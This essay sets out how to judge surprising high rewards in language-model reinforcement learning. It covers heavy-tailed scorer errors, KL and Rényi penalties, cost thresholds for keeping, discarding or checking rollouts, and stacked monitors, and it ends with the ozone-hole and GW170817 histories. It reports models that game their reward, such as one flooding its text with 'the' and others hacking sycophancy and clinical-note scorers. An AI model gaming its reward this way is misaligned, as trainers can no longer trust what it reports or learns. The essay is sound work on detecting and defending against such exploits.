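The difference comes from how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Among standard normal errors above 4, only 0.9% exceed 5, and among those above 9, only 0.007% exceed 10. Larger errors become so rare that a very high reward almost has to include some true value. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. Then 51% of errors above 4 exceed 5, and 97% of errors above 99 exceed 100. One huge error can now account for nearly all of a very high reward, and this happens about equally often in good and bad rollouts, so the reward carries almost no information about value.

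Exponential errors lie between these cases because the chance of one more unit of error stays constant as the error grows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied them in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using a true goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection becomes stricter, the average true goal rises to a plateau. With power-law errors, such as those with the 1/t³ tail, the average rises at first and then falls back to its level without selection.

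El-Mhamdi and Hoang used that analysis to derive a rough guide to how strict a selector can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, choosing a top fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%. Picking the best of sixteen rollouts would need a correlation of about 0.998 by the same formula. They found the opposite when the true goal has a heavier power-law tail than the error. In that case, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1 as the selector becomes stricter, so the measure becomes more trustworthy.

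Both theorems describe a limit that a training run may never approach. The example with rare large errors satisfies the conditions of Theorem 6, because even its glitches are normally distributed. Belief eventually recovers in that example, at a rate of about 1/101 of the reward, but it doesn't return to its peak of 2.78 until the reward reaches about 281. A trainer who knew only that the errors were light-tailed would trust a reward of 6 far too much.

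### Why a KL penalty does not help with heavy tails

Training usually includes a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting version. KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, averaged over the new model's outputs. Kwa and colleagues proved that if rewards under the starting model are heavy-tailed, then for any target reward, some model reaches it on average with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

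The construction makes extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose again that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so only one output in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. A model that produces rewards above a million only once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. A model can therefore exploit more extreme errors with a smaller KL divergence. If the extreme rewards are all errors, its average reward rises with almost no gain in true value.

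The theorem shows that such models exist, though a bounded reward rules the problem out. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that whether training finds one depends on the details of the process. In a demonstration, they trained a small language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus based on the number of times "the" appeared, and set the KL penalty to adjust automatically towards a fixed target. The model at first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual, and later filled its output with the word while its reward passed a billion.

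Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence. One version averages the probability ratio before taking the logarithm, so a few enormous ratios dominate. For the two models above, it gives about 11.5 and 18.4, so the more extreme strategy now receives the larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards, and in their experiments it kept the reward closer to the true objective than KL did. But the divergence depends only on probabilities, so it penalizes a one-in-a-billion discovery as heavily as a one-in-a-billion exploit.

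### Evidence about real scorers

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether actual rewards are heavy-tailed, using two reward models, which are networks that score text by predicted human preference. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

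Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experiments also included a search for inputs that Starling would overrate. The best input found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence, at least for these two models, against the kind of error that the KL theorem requires, which is extreme but reachable with little KL divergence. The result has little bearing on rewards that a program calculates. A speedup, for instance, is the baseline time divided by the new time, and if a glitch can make the recorded new time arbitrarily close to zero, the speedup has a power-law tail.

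Typical outputs can also give a misleading picture of a scorer's errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the starting model writes bad outputs with a small probability ε, and the scorer wrongly prefers them to good ones. Suppose that ε is 0.001, good outputs deserve and receive a reward of 0, and bad ones deserve −1 but receive +1. The scorer's average squared error is only 0.004, and a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones. Yet if strong optimisation multiplies the odds of a bad output by e¹⁰, bad outputs make up 96% of what the model writes.

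Dandapanthula and colleagues recommend having experts label outputs that the optimised model might produce, with extra weight on its rarer ones. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the scorer with these labels reduced reward hacking, while using labels on the starting model's outputs did not. A trainer estimating base rates for surprising successes should likewise use high-scoring rollouts.

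### When errors depend on true value

Theorems 5 and 6 assume that a bad rollout and a good one are equally likely to receive any given error. Exploits violate this assumption, as they violate Anscombe's similar assumption about spurious readings. Kwa and colleagues say the theorems' assumption seems false in practice, and that intuitively reasonable ways of weakening it make the result false.

They give a counterexample in which every error is light-tailed and averages zero. True values are standard normal. Rollouts with values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with variance 4, and all others receive a perfectly accurate score. A reward of 4 is then about 150 times as likely to come from a mediocre rollout with a lucky error as from a rollout that deserves it. However high the reward goes, the expected true value never grows beyond 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but normal errors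 favour the best of the mediocre rollouts, which makes the limit 1.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance for every true value, but have heavier tails for worse rollouts. As selection becomes stricter, the expected true value of the selected rollouts falls towards minus infinity. The scorer would look equally accurate for good and bad rollouts if judged only by its bias and variance.

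This dependence may explain why an earlier study by Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation against small reward models eventually made outputs worse, which shouldn't happen if the errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the features that earn undeserved reward are themselves undesirable, though they don't rule out heavy-tailed errors in Gao's reward models.

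### Evidence that is too good to be true

A trainer who doubts a high reward might rerun the scorer, or run many tests to see whether they agree. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) calculated how much agreement helps when the whole procedure may have failed. Their first example is a Roman pot that is equally likely to come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But for 1% of pots, the workshop's methods make the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made.

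After one positive result, the probability that the pot is British is 70%. It peaks at about 95% after five positives in a row, then falls to about 62% after twenty and continues towards 50% as more positives follow. An ordinary British pot should produce about six negatives in twenty tests, so twenty straight positives suggest that the pot is contaminated, in which case the test gives no information about where it was made.

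Gunn and colleagues applied the same model to witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up, using experimental error rates. If 1% of line-ups are biased so that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which acquitted a defendant if all 23 judges voted to convict. In their model, such a unanimous vote leaves the probability of guilt barely above 50%.

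The last example from Gunn and colleagues is a computer program that tests whether a number is prime. Each round wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error could change the program so that it accepts every number, and running more rounds on the same machine can't reduce that risk. They put the chance of such an error at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated risk.

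The same limit applies to repeating the check that 99% of discoveries and 2% of exploits pass. If the check's errors on the second run are independent of its errors on the first, passing the second run raises the probability of a discovery from 83% to 99.6%. But if the same 2% of exploits pass every time, the probability stays at 83%.

### Which facts about a task matter

The odds that a success with a given reward is genuine equal the rate at which genuine rollouts earn that reward divided by the rate at which errors produce it. A higher reward should therefore raise belief in the success if genuine results become rarer more slowly than errors do, and lower it if they become rarer faster. Whether a higher reward raises or lowers belief can change as rewards increase, as it does between 3 and 4 in the contaminated example.

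Tasks differ greatly in how much real improvement is possible. A good rewrite may make a carelessly written program run dozens of times faster, but a routine that experts have tuned for years may have little left to gain, so an 18-fold speedup is much more suspicious for the tuned routine. The trainer also needs to know how large the scorer's errors can be, since a broken timer can make a 1.4-fold speedup look like a 30-fold one, which is far beyond the effect of a rounding error.

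When rewards are pass-or-fail, every success earns the same reward of 1, so the difficulty of the task, rather than the size of the reward, helps indicate whether a success is genuine. Suppose that exploits occur in 0.1% of rollouts on every task. If honest attempts solve a task half the time, a success is genuine with probability 99.8%. If they solve it once in 10,000 attempts, that probability falls to about 9%.

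## Theory: when to keep, discard or check a surprising result

A success with only a 9% chance of being genuine may still be worth using in training, depending on how bad it would be to reinforce an exploit or lose a discovery.

### The cost threshold

Let p be the probability that a surprising success is a discovery, E the cost of reinforcing an exploit and D the cost of losing a discovery. Keeping the rollout is a mistake if it is an exploit, so keeping loses (1 − p) × E on average. Discarding it is a mistake if it is a discovery, so discarding loses p × D. Keeping is the better choice when (1 − p) × E is less than p × D, which rearranges to

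p > E / (E + D)

Suppose that E is 10 and D is 100, in any unit. The threshold is then 10/110, or 1/11, which is also the probability in the earlier base-rate example. At that probability, the expected loss is 9.09 whether the trainer keeps the result (10/11 × 10) or discards it (1/11 × 100), so the trainer has no reason to prefer either. If E and D were equal, the threshold would be 1/2.

This follows from the general rule of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) states for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Doctors use this rule too. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. Treating a healthy patient is like reinforcing an exploit, and leaving a sick one untreated is like losing a discovery.

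Only the ratio of D to E affects the threshold. If D is a thousand times E, the trainer should keep a success that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being genuine. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds this pattern in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates defends searching for knowledge even if the search may be hopeless. Jeffrey gives knowledge a value of 1,000 and calculates that the search is rational even if its chance of success is only 0.001.

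The trainer should penalise a rollout only if the probability p that it is a discovery is lower than the threshold for screening. Suppose that penalising an exploit is 2 units better than screening it, because the model learns to avoid it, but penalising a discovery is 50 units worse. Penalising is then better than screening only if p is below 2/52, or 3.8%. The trainer should screen the rollout if p is between 3.8% and 9.1%, and keep it if p is above 9.1%.

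Clipping is often a poor compromise between keeping and discarding a surprising result. If half the influence does half the harm and brings half the benefit, the expected loss from clipping is halfway between the losses from keeping and discarding, so it can't be lower than both. Clipping can be the best choice only if it preserves a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. For example, if half the influence still did half the harm but preserved 80% of a discovery's benefit, the expected loss from clipping at the threshold would be 6.36 instead of 9.09.

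### What a check is worth

A perfect check would let the trainer keep every discovery and discard every exploit. Its value is therefore the loss the trainer would expect from keeping or discarding the result unchecked, whichever loss is smaller.

| Probability of a discovery | Loss from keeping | Loss from discarding | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/11 | 9.09 | 9.09 | 9.09 |
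| 30% | 7.00 | 30.00 | 7.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 90.00 | 1.00 |

The value of a check peaks at the threshold because a check helps only when it changes the decision. At 1%, the trainer would discard the rollout without a check, and the check reverses that decision one time in a hundred. As p rises towards 1/11, the check rescues more discoveries. Above 1/11, the trainer would keep the rollout without a check, so the check can only catch exploits, which become rarer as p rises. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* applies the same principle to medical tests, which are useful only if their results are likely to affect how the doctor manages the patient.

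Real checks make errors and use resources. The check in the base-rate example passes 99% of discoveries and 2% of exploits. At a probability of 1/11, a trainer who acts on its result loses an average of 0.09 from discarded discoveries and 0.18 from exploits that pass. An error-free check would be worth 9.09, so this one is worth 9.09 − 0.27 = 8.82.

If this check adds a loss of 1, the trainer should use it when p is between 1.2% and 81%. If it adds a loss of 5, the range narrows to 5.2% to 44%. Pauker and Kassirer defined the same two limits for doctors, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains. A doctor should rule out the disease without a test when its probability is below the testing threshold, and treat without a test when it is above the test-treatment threshold.

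Even a check that uses no resources is useless if p is extreme enough. If p is 0.1%, passing the check would raise the probability of a discovery to only 4.7%. That is still below the 1/11 (about 9.1%) threshold for keeping the rollout, so the trainer would discard it whatever the result.

### Chow's reject option

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) formally analyzes classifiers that may decline to answer. In this literature, to "reject" a case means to decline to classify it, whereas Anscombe used the word to mean discarding a reading. In the simplest version, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, so the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c.

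*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If c is 0.2, the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines to answer. It doesn't need an exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. A monitor that follows such a rule needs to be accurate mainly near its thresholds.

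A monitor's limits for keeping and discarding results are not symmetrical, because one mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the loss is 100 for discarding a genuine success, 10 for keeping an error, and 1 for holding a rollout to check it. If checking always leads to the right verdict, the monitor should hold any rollout with a 1% to 90% probability of being genuine. It should hold far more doubtful successes than it discards, because the loss from discarding a discovery is so large in this example.

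Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the classifier declines. Suppose that lowering c from 0.20 to 0.19 makes it decline another 1% of cases. Its guesses in those cases had a 19% to 20% chance of being wrong, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. Adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without needing the right answers.

All this assumes the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

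The errors are likely to be worst for unfamiliar cases. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons to decline to classify a case, ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if similar cases have had different labels, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a novel case as one from a region with little or no training data. A monitor may rate a novel strategy as 99% likely to be an exploit only because known exploits are the closest examples in its training data. Chow's rule would then discard the strategy without a check. Since many discoveries are novel, a trainer needs a separate measure of unfamiliarity, and should use it to send rollouts to a check instead of removing them.

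### Requiring several approvals

Trainers can also combine several filters. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how organisations combine the judgments of fallible people, who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In a "hierarchy", every reviewer must approve a project, while in a "polyarchy" one approval is enough. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

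Suppose that 100 discoveries and 1,000 exploits reach a set of filters. Each filter passes 90% of discoveries and 20% of exploits, and the filters' errors are independent. Each discarded discovery again counts as a loss of 100, and each reinforced exploit as a loss of 10.

| A rollout counts if it passes | Discoveries lost | Exploits kept | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter, used alone | 10 | 200 | 3,000 |
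| Both of two filters | 19 | 40 | 2,300 |
| All of three filters | 27.1 | 8 | 2,790 |
| At least one of two filters | 1 | 360 | 3,700 |

A second filter stops another 160 exploits, preventing a loss of 1,600, but also discards another nine discoveries, a loss of 900. A third filter stops only 32 more exploits, preventing a loss of 320, but discards 8.1 more discoveries, a loss of 810. Fewer exploits remain for each new filter to catch, but each filter still removes a tenth of the remaining discoveries.

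*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives a test for whether to require one approval or two. The choice affects only projects that one reviewer approves and the other rejects, so the organisation should require just one approval if those projects are worth accepting on average. In the example, the two filters disagree about 18 discoveries and 320 exploits, so a rollout they disagree about has a 5.3% probability of being a discovery. This is below the threshold of 1/11, so the trainer should require both approvals. Requiring one would be better if the loss from missing a discovery were more than about 178.

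Mixed arrangements can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the trainer has two pairs of filters and keeps a rollout if it passes both filters in at least one pair. On average, this discards 3.61 discoveries and keeps 78.4 exploits, for a total loss of 1,145. Sah and Stiglitz show that with enough layers of this kind, even poor reviewers can achieve perfect selection, and that only the cost of the reviews prevents it. This result depends on the filters making independent errors, so four copies of one monitor would do no better than a single copy.

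Reviewers may also change their standards according to who else is reviewing. The working-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) shows that reviewers should be stricter when a single approval is enough (a polyarchy) than when every reviewer must approve (a hierarchy). If standards are fixed, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy. But in an example with optimal standards, where good projects gain as much as bad ones lose, the polyarchy did better whenever good projects were in the minority. A trainer who adds a second filter should therefore readjust the first before judging whether the combination helps.

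### Repeated chances

The calculations so far treat each surprising success as a single event, but in training a method may appear many times, and each time it has another chance to pass the filter.

Suppose a filter has a 30% false alarm rate and its errors are independent. A discovery that turns up three times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If the filter instead flags that strategy every time, the discovery never gets through.

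Both filters could have the same overall false alarm rate, and so could one in between. Suppose this third filter always flags a fifth of all discoveries and has a 12.5% chance of flagging each appearance of the others. Its false alarm rate is again 30%, but a discovery that appears three times has only an 80% chance of getting through at least once, and further appearances hardly help. A trainer needs to know whether the filter repeatedly flags the same discoveries by mistake, which the overall rate doesn't show.

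If the filter's errors are independent, repeated attempts also make an exploit more likely to get through. A filter that misses 10% of exploits will pass at least one of 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and training then reinforces the exploit.

Whether a surprising success is screened out or penalized determines its effect over many appearances. A lone success among sixteen rollouts has an advantage of +3.87 if it counts, −3.87 if a penalty sets its reward to −1, and no influence if it is screened out. The table gives the average advantage per appearance.

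| | Discovery, flagged 30% of the time | Exploit, flagged 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | +2.71 | +0.39 |
| Penalty | +1.55 | −3.10 |

Screening slows the exploit's growth but never reverses it, because only the rollouts the monitor missed affect the model. A penalty pushes the model away from any method the monitor flags more than half the time. This may partly explain why penalties suppressed cheating better than screening in *Steering RL Training*. A penalty also makes consistent false alarms much worse, since a discovery the monitor flags 90% of the time gets the same −3.10 as the exploit.

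Checks are also more valuable when methods recur. If a method is likely to appear ten times and one verdict applies to all ten cases, a perfect check at the threshold is worth up to 90.9 instead of 9.09. Trainers therefore have good reason to group flagged rollouts by method and check the methods that recur.

### Inductive risk: who decides what a mistake costs

The threshold of 1/11 assumes that losing a discovery is ten times as bad as reinforcing an exploit. Measuring the rollouts cannot determine this ratio. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

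Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid making value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. "How sure we need to be" depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

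Jeffrey used this argument to reach the opposite conclusion. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is safe may be probable enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but not for a doctor to inoculate a child, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both. Jeffrey argued that scientists should therefore report the probability, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis, and let each user weigh how bad an error would be.

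Rudner had already answered a similar proposal by pointing out that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either. He considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he denied that they could save Rudner's view.

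Jeffrey's division of labour suits a filter quite well. The monitor can output a probability, and the trainers of a research prototype and of a widely used product can apply different thresholds to it. But the rollout must either affect the model or not, so somebody still has to choose each threshold, and Jeffrey's reply only moves the value judgment to that person.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives another reason to doubt that the probability can be free of such judgments. Her main example is a study of rats that received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists examined the same liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven experts settled their disagreements by majority vote. If a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless, dioxin looks safer and the public may get too little protection, while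 calling them all cancerous may lead to needless regulation. Douglas argues that scientists must weigh these consequences when they classify the slides and when they decide whether to discard data as unreliable.

The people who label examples for a monitor also face borderline cases, such as rollouts that replaced the test but still solved the problem. If they label all of these as exploits, the monitor will assign similar rollouts a lower probability of being discoveries, and a trainer who sees only the final number won't know why. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument from inductive risk to classifiers in general. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, considers some arguments of this type too hasty, but agrees that using an algorithm in practice inevitably involves value judgments.

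Good evidence makes these judgments less important. Douglas accepts that the consequences of error matter little when there is almost no chance of one. In the running example, a success that passes the check has odds of 4.95 to 1 of being a discovery, so the trainer should keep it unless keeping an exploit is at least 4.95 times as bad as discarding a discovery. A success that fails the check has odds of 1 to 980, so the trainer should discard it unless discarding a discovery is more than 980 times as bad as keeping an exploit. People who disagree widely about how bad each error is can therefore agree on what to do after a check.

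### Quantities that are rarely known

A trainer seldom knows any of the numbers in the threshold formula. The loss from discarding a discovery is the hardest to estimate, because nobody sees what the model would have learned from it or whether the method would have appeared again. The harm from an exploit depends on how far it spreads before somebody notices, and on whether the trainer can return to an earlier saved version of the model. Estimating the probability p requires base rates for both exploits and discoveries. The monitor's error rates on unfamiliar strategies are uncertain because its test examples are mostly familiar ones, and few trainers will know how often it repeats the same error.

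Experience in medicine suggests that a quick solution is unlikely. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that researchers have tried several times to quantify the treatment threshold but still disagree on the best method.

A trainer can still use an existing filter's threshold to work out how it weighs the two mistakes. Discarding every result with less than a 50% chance of being genuine implies that keeping an exploit is as bad as losing a discovery, while raising the threshold to 90% implies that it is nine times as bad. People may find it easier to say whether such a ratio is absurd than to name the right one.

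If p is unknown, the trainer could use the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which chooses the action whose worst possible loss is smallest. Keeping a success can lose at most 10 and discarding it can lose 100, so the criterion favours keeping everything. Jeffrey considered it too pessimistic as a general rule because it treats nature as an opponent who arranges the facts to hurt us. That assumption is less strange in reinforcement learning, where optimisation does push the policy towards the scorer's flaws. But the trainer must still estimate the possible losses. If one reinforced exploit could spread through the run and do 1,000 units of damage, the criterion would favour discarding everything.

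## Case histories: anomalies set aside that proved real

A trainer rarely learns which discoveries a filter has removed, but scientists sometimes find out what they missed when another group makes the same discovery or somebody returns to the stored data. In each of the four cases below, scientists or their software doubted or set aside a measurement that later proved real. These cases show how this mistake happens but not how often, because people seldom write histories of anomalies that turn out to be errors.

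### The popular story of the ozone hole

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that can cause skin cancer. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large fall in springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone since late 1978, so people wondered why NASA had not reported the fall first.

In the popular account, NASA's software had thrown away the low ozone readings as errors, and NASA found them only when it went back to its data after Farman's paper. The German statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim heard a version that blamed robust statistical methods, which give outliers less weight. Pukelsheim (1990) recounts in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that several colleagues knew the story but none could supply any facts.

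Pukelsheim then asked NASA, and Richard McPeters, the head of its Ozone Processing Team, replied by letter in April 1990. McPeters traced the myth to a television interview in which a colleague explained why NASA had not been first. The colleague had not been directly involved in processing the ozone data at the time, and his answer was wrong. People kept telling the story after the correction. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) that he had often told it himself.

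### A flag for low readings

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains why the satellite's software flagged extreme ozone readings. The satellite's instruments measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. Calculating ozone from this light is unstable, because a small error in the measurement can cause a large error in the result. To stabilise the calculation, the software used 21 standard profiles of how ozone typically varies with height, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 DU. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. McPeters's letter gives the lower limit for the flag as 180 DU.

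There were good reasons for such a limit. One of the instruments made about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding or transmission errors spoiled a small fraction of them. Random noise also had more effect when the sun was low in the sky, as it is in the Antarctic spring. According to McPeters, nobody had reported a reliable measurement below 180 DU before 1983. Scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and air conditioners, to destroy some ozone, but their models predicted a global loss of only about 1% per decade. A drop from a normal Antarctic reading of about 300 DU to 180 DU would be a loss of 40%.

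The software kept the flagged readings. In mid-1984, the number of flags rose suddenly when the team processed the data for October 1983. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The filter helped to reveal the ozone hole because its flags were the first sign of it.

Farman remembered this differently. In an oral history quoted in a reader's comment below Schmidt's article, he said that NASA's software had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. He agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings. Bhartia and McPeters have an interest in defending their team, but a conference abstract supports their version. The team submitted it in December 1984, five months before Farman's paper appeared, and it discussed the low readings.

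The software still rejected much of the flagged Antarctic data until the team gave it profiles for lower amounts of ozone. The team made these by linearly extrapolating from the 200 and 250 DU profiles. The new profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the resulting maps were close to those later made with correct profiles. The flag was a case of what Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty, because it meant that the software could not judge the reading. It was not evidence that the reading was wrong.

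### The false reading at the South Pole

The team first suspected the satellite. Its designers had planned for it to last one year, and contamination had damaged both of its ultraviolet instruments within a year of launch. The team soon ruled out a malfunction as the cause of the low readings. Schmidt adds that readings outside the Antarctic were normal, which would be surprising if the instrument had failed.

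Next, the team compared the satellite data with readings from a trusted ground instrument at the South Pole. This was a proper check because the ground instrument didn't share the satellite's flaws. The ground readings were about 300 DU, while the satellite's were below 180.

The ground readings were wrong because they were taken at the wrong wavelengths, and the scientists responsible retracted them in 1986. Halley Bay had correct readings, but they were not in the international archive that NASA used. The team could next compare satellite and ground readings in October 1984, when the South Pole station sent it new data directly, and these agreed with the satellite data. Bhartia told Hansen (2012, *Discovering the ozone hole*) that the team was highly confident in the result by December.

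The check in the earlier base-rate example passes 99% of discoveries and 2% of exploits. Suppose the team had initially thought the low readings were equally likely to be real or false. If the readings had then failed such a check, the probability that they were real would have fallen to 1%. Passing a second, independent check of the same quality would have raised it to only 34%. So the team also needed its other evidence, such as the normal readings elsewhere and its failure to find any fault in the satellite. Learning why the first check had wrongly rejected the readings would have helped more than a second check, because the failure would then no longer have counted against them.

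### Causes of the delay

The table follows the October 1983 data from measurement to public presentation, using the dates that Bhartia and McPeters give.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for processing | October 1983 to June 1984 | 8 months |
| Waiting for a reliable comparison | June to October 1984 | 4 months |
| Preparing the abstract | October to December 1984 | 2 months |
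| Waiting for the conference | December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 months |

The other accounts put the start of processing slightly later, in July 1984 (McPeters's letter) or August (Schmidt). The backlog existed because computers were slow and there were no digital links for sending the data.

On 10 October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellite data could confirm ozone readings of around 200 DU at Halley Bay. His letter reached a group that worked with balloons and rockets. There is no record that anyone there passed the question to the satellite team, who could not have answered it because they had not yet processed the data. Shanklin later recalled that he had also asked NASA's satellite ozone centre and received no reply.

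The software's limited range seems to have caused the shortest of the three delays. The team examined the flags within days, though it also needed some time to make new profiles. The false reference delayed the work by about four months and the backlog by about eight. Schmidt concludes that the main problem was poor communication between separate groups of researchers, and the dates support his conclusion. At a 1984 conference, the Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had also reported unusually low ozone, but few people noticed.

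In Prague in August 1985, three months after Farman's paper, Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the ozone hole. It showed ozone loss over an area the size of a continent, which a single ground station could not have established. A backlog of checks could do more lasting harm in a training run, because the model would have changed by the time anyone confirmed that a rollout was a discovery.

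### GW170817: a glitch in the strongest data

A gravitational wave slightly changes distances as it passes. The LIGO observatory measures these changes with two detectors, in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Both have glitches, short bursts of noise that can resemble a signal. A glitch at one site is unrelated to glitches at the other, so LIGO searched for signals that appeared in both detectors at nearly the same time.

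On 17 August 2017, LIGO and the Virgo detector in Italy made their first observation of two neutron stars spiralling together, an event named GW170817. The signal was strongest at LIGO's Livingston detector, at 26.4 times the noise level, compared with 18.8 at LIGO's Hanford detector and 2.0 at Virgo (Abbott et al., 2017, *GW170817*). But 1.1 seconds before the stars merged, a glitch overloaded part of the Livingston control system for less than 5 milliseconds. Each detector has a glitch of this kind every few hours, and nobody knows the cause.

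The automatic system rejected the Livingston signal because of the glitch, leaving only Hanford's. *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts for Multi-Messenger Astronomy* (2019) explains that the alert rules at the time excluded candidates from a single detector. However, NASA's Fermi satellite had independently detected a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds after the merger. Scientists then looked at plots of the data from both LIGO sites and saw the long, rising signal of a merger in each.

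LIGO and Virgo sent astronomers a first notice 27 minutes after the merger, but it didn't include a position they could use to point their telescopes. A useful map of the source's position took 5 hours and 14 minutes because the team first had to remove the glitch, according to *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025). The map narrowed the search to 31 square degrees of sky. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) reports that astronomers found a new point of light in the galaxy NGC 4993 less than 11 hours after the merger. Its early blue light faded within 48 hours, so astronomers would have lost some of the evidence if the map had taken days.

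The automatic system had rejected a signal that lasted about 100 seconds because of noise that lasted less than 5 milliseconds. Pankow, Chatziioannou and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation of the instrumental noise transient in gravitational-wave data surrounding GW170817*, describe treatments that discard less data. For the urgent map, the team cut out 0.2 seconds of data around the glitch, which was quick but removed a little of the signal. Over the following days, they modelled the shape of the glitch and subtracted it. They could separate the glitch from the signal because a real wave appears consistently in several detectors and a glitch appears in only one.

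Pankow and colleagues tested this method by adding simulated mergers to data that contained similar glitches, and it recovered the mergers' properties without noticeable bias. Trainers can sometimes do something similar. If one of ten timing measurements of a program is faulty, they can score the program on the other nine instead of discarding the whole rollout.

LIGO and Virgo issued 14 alerts during the observing run that included GW170817, and six of them proved to be real events. *Low-Latency Gravitational Wave Alerts* names two of the six, besides GW170817, that the automatic procedures handled badly and experts had to recover. One arrived during routine maintenance at Hanford, and its alert went out 13.6 hours later. The other arrived while a detector's calibration was abnormal, and its alert went out 6.6 hours later.

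Removing the safeguards would have been a poor solution, though. People reviewed every candidate before an alert went out, and they rejected about half because of glitches. The designers also knew that an automatic veto could block a real signal, so they used it only for severe noise.

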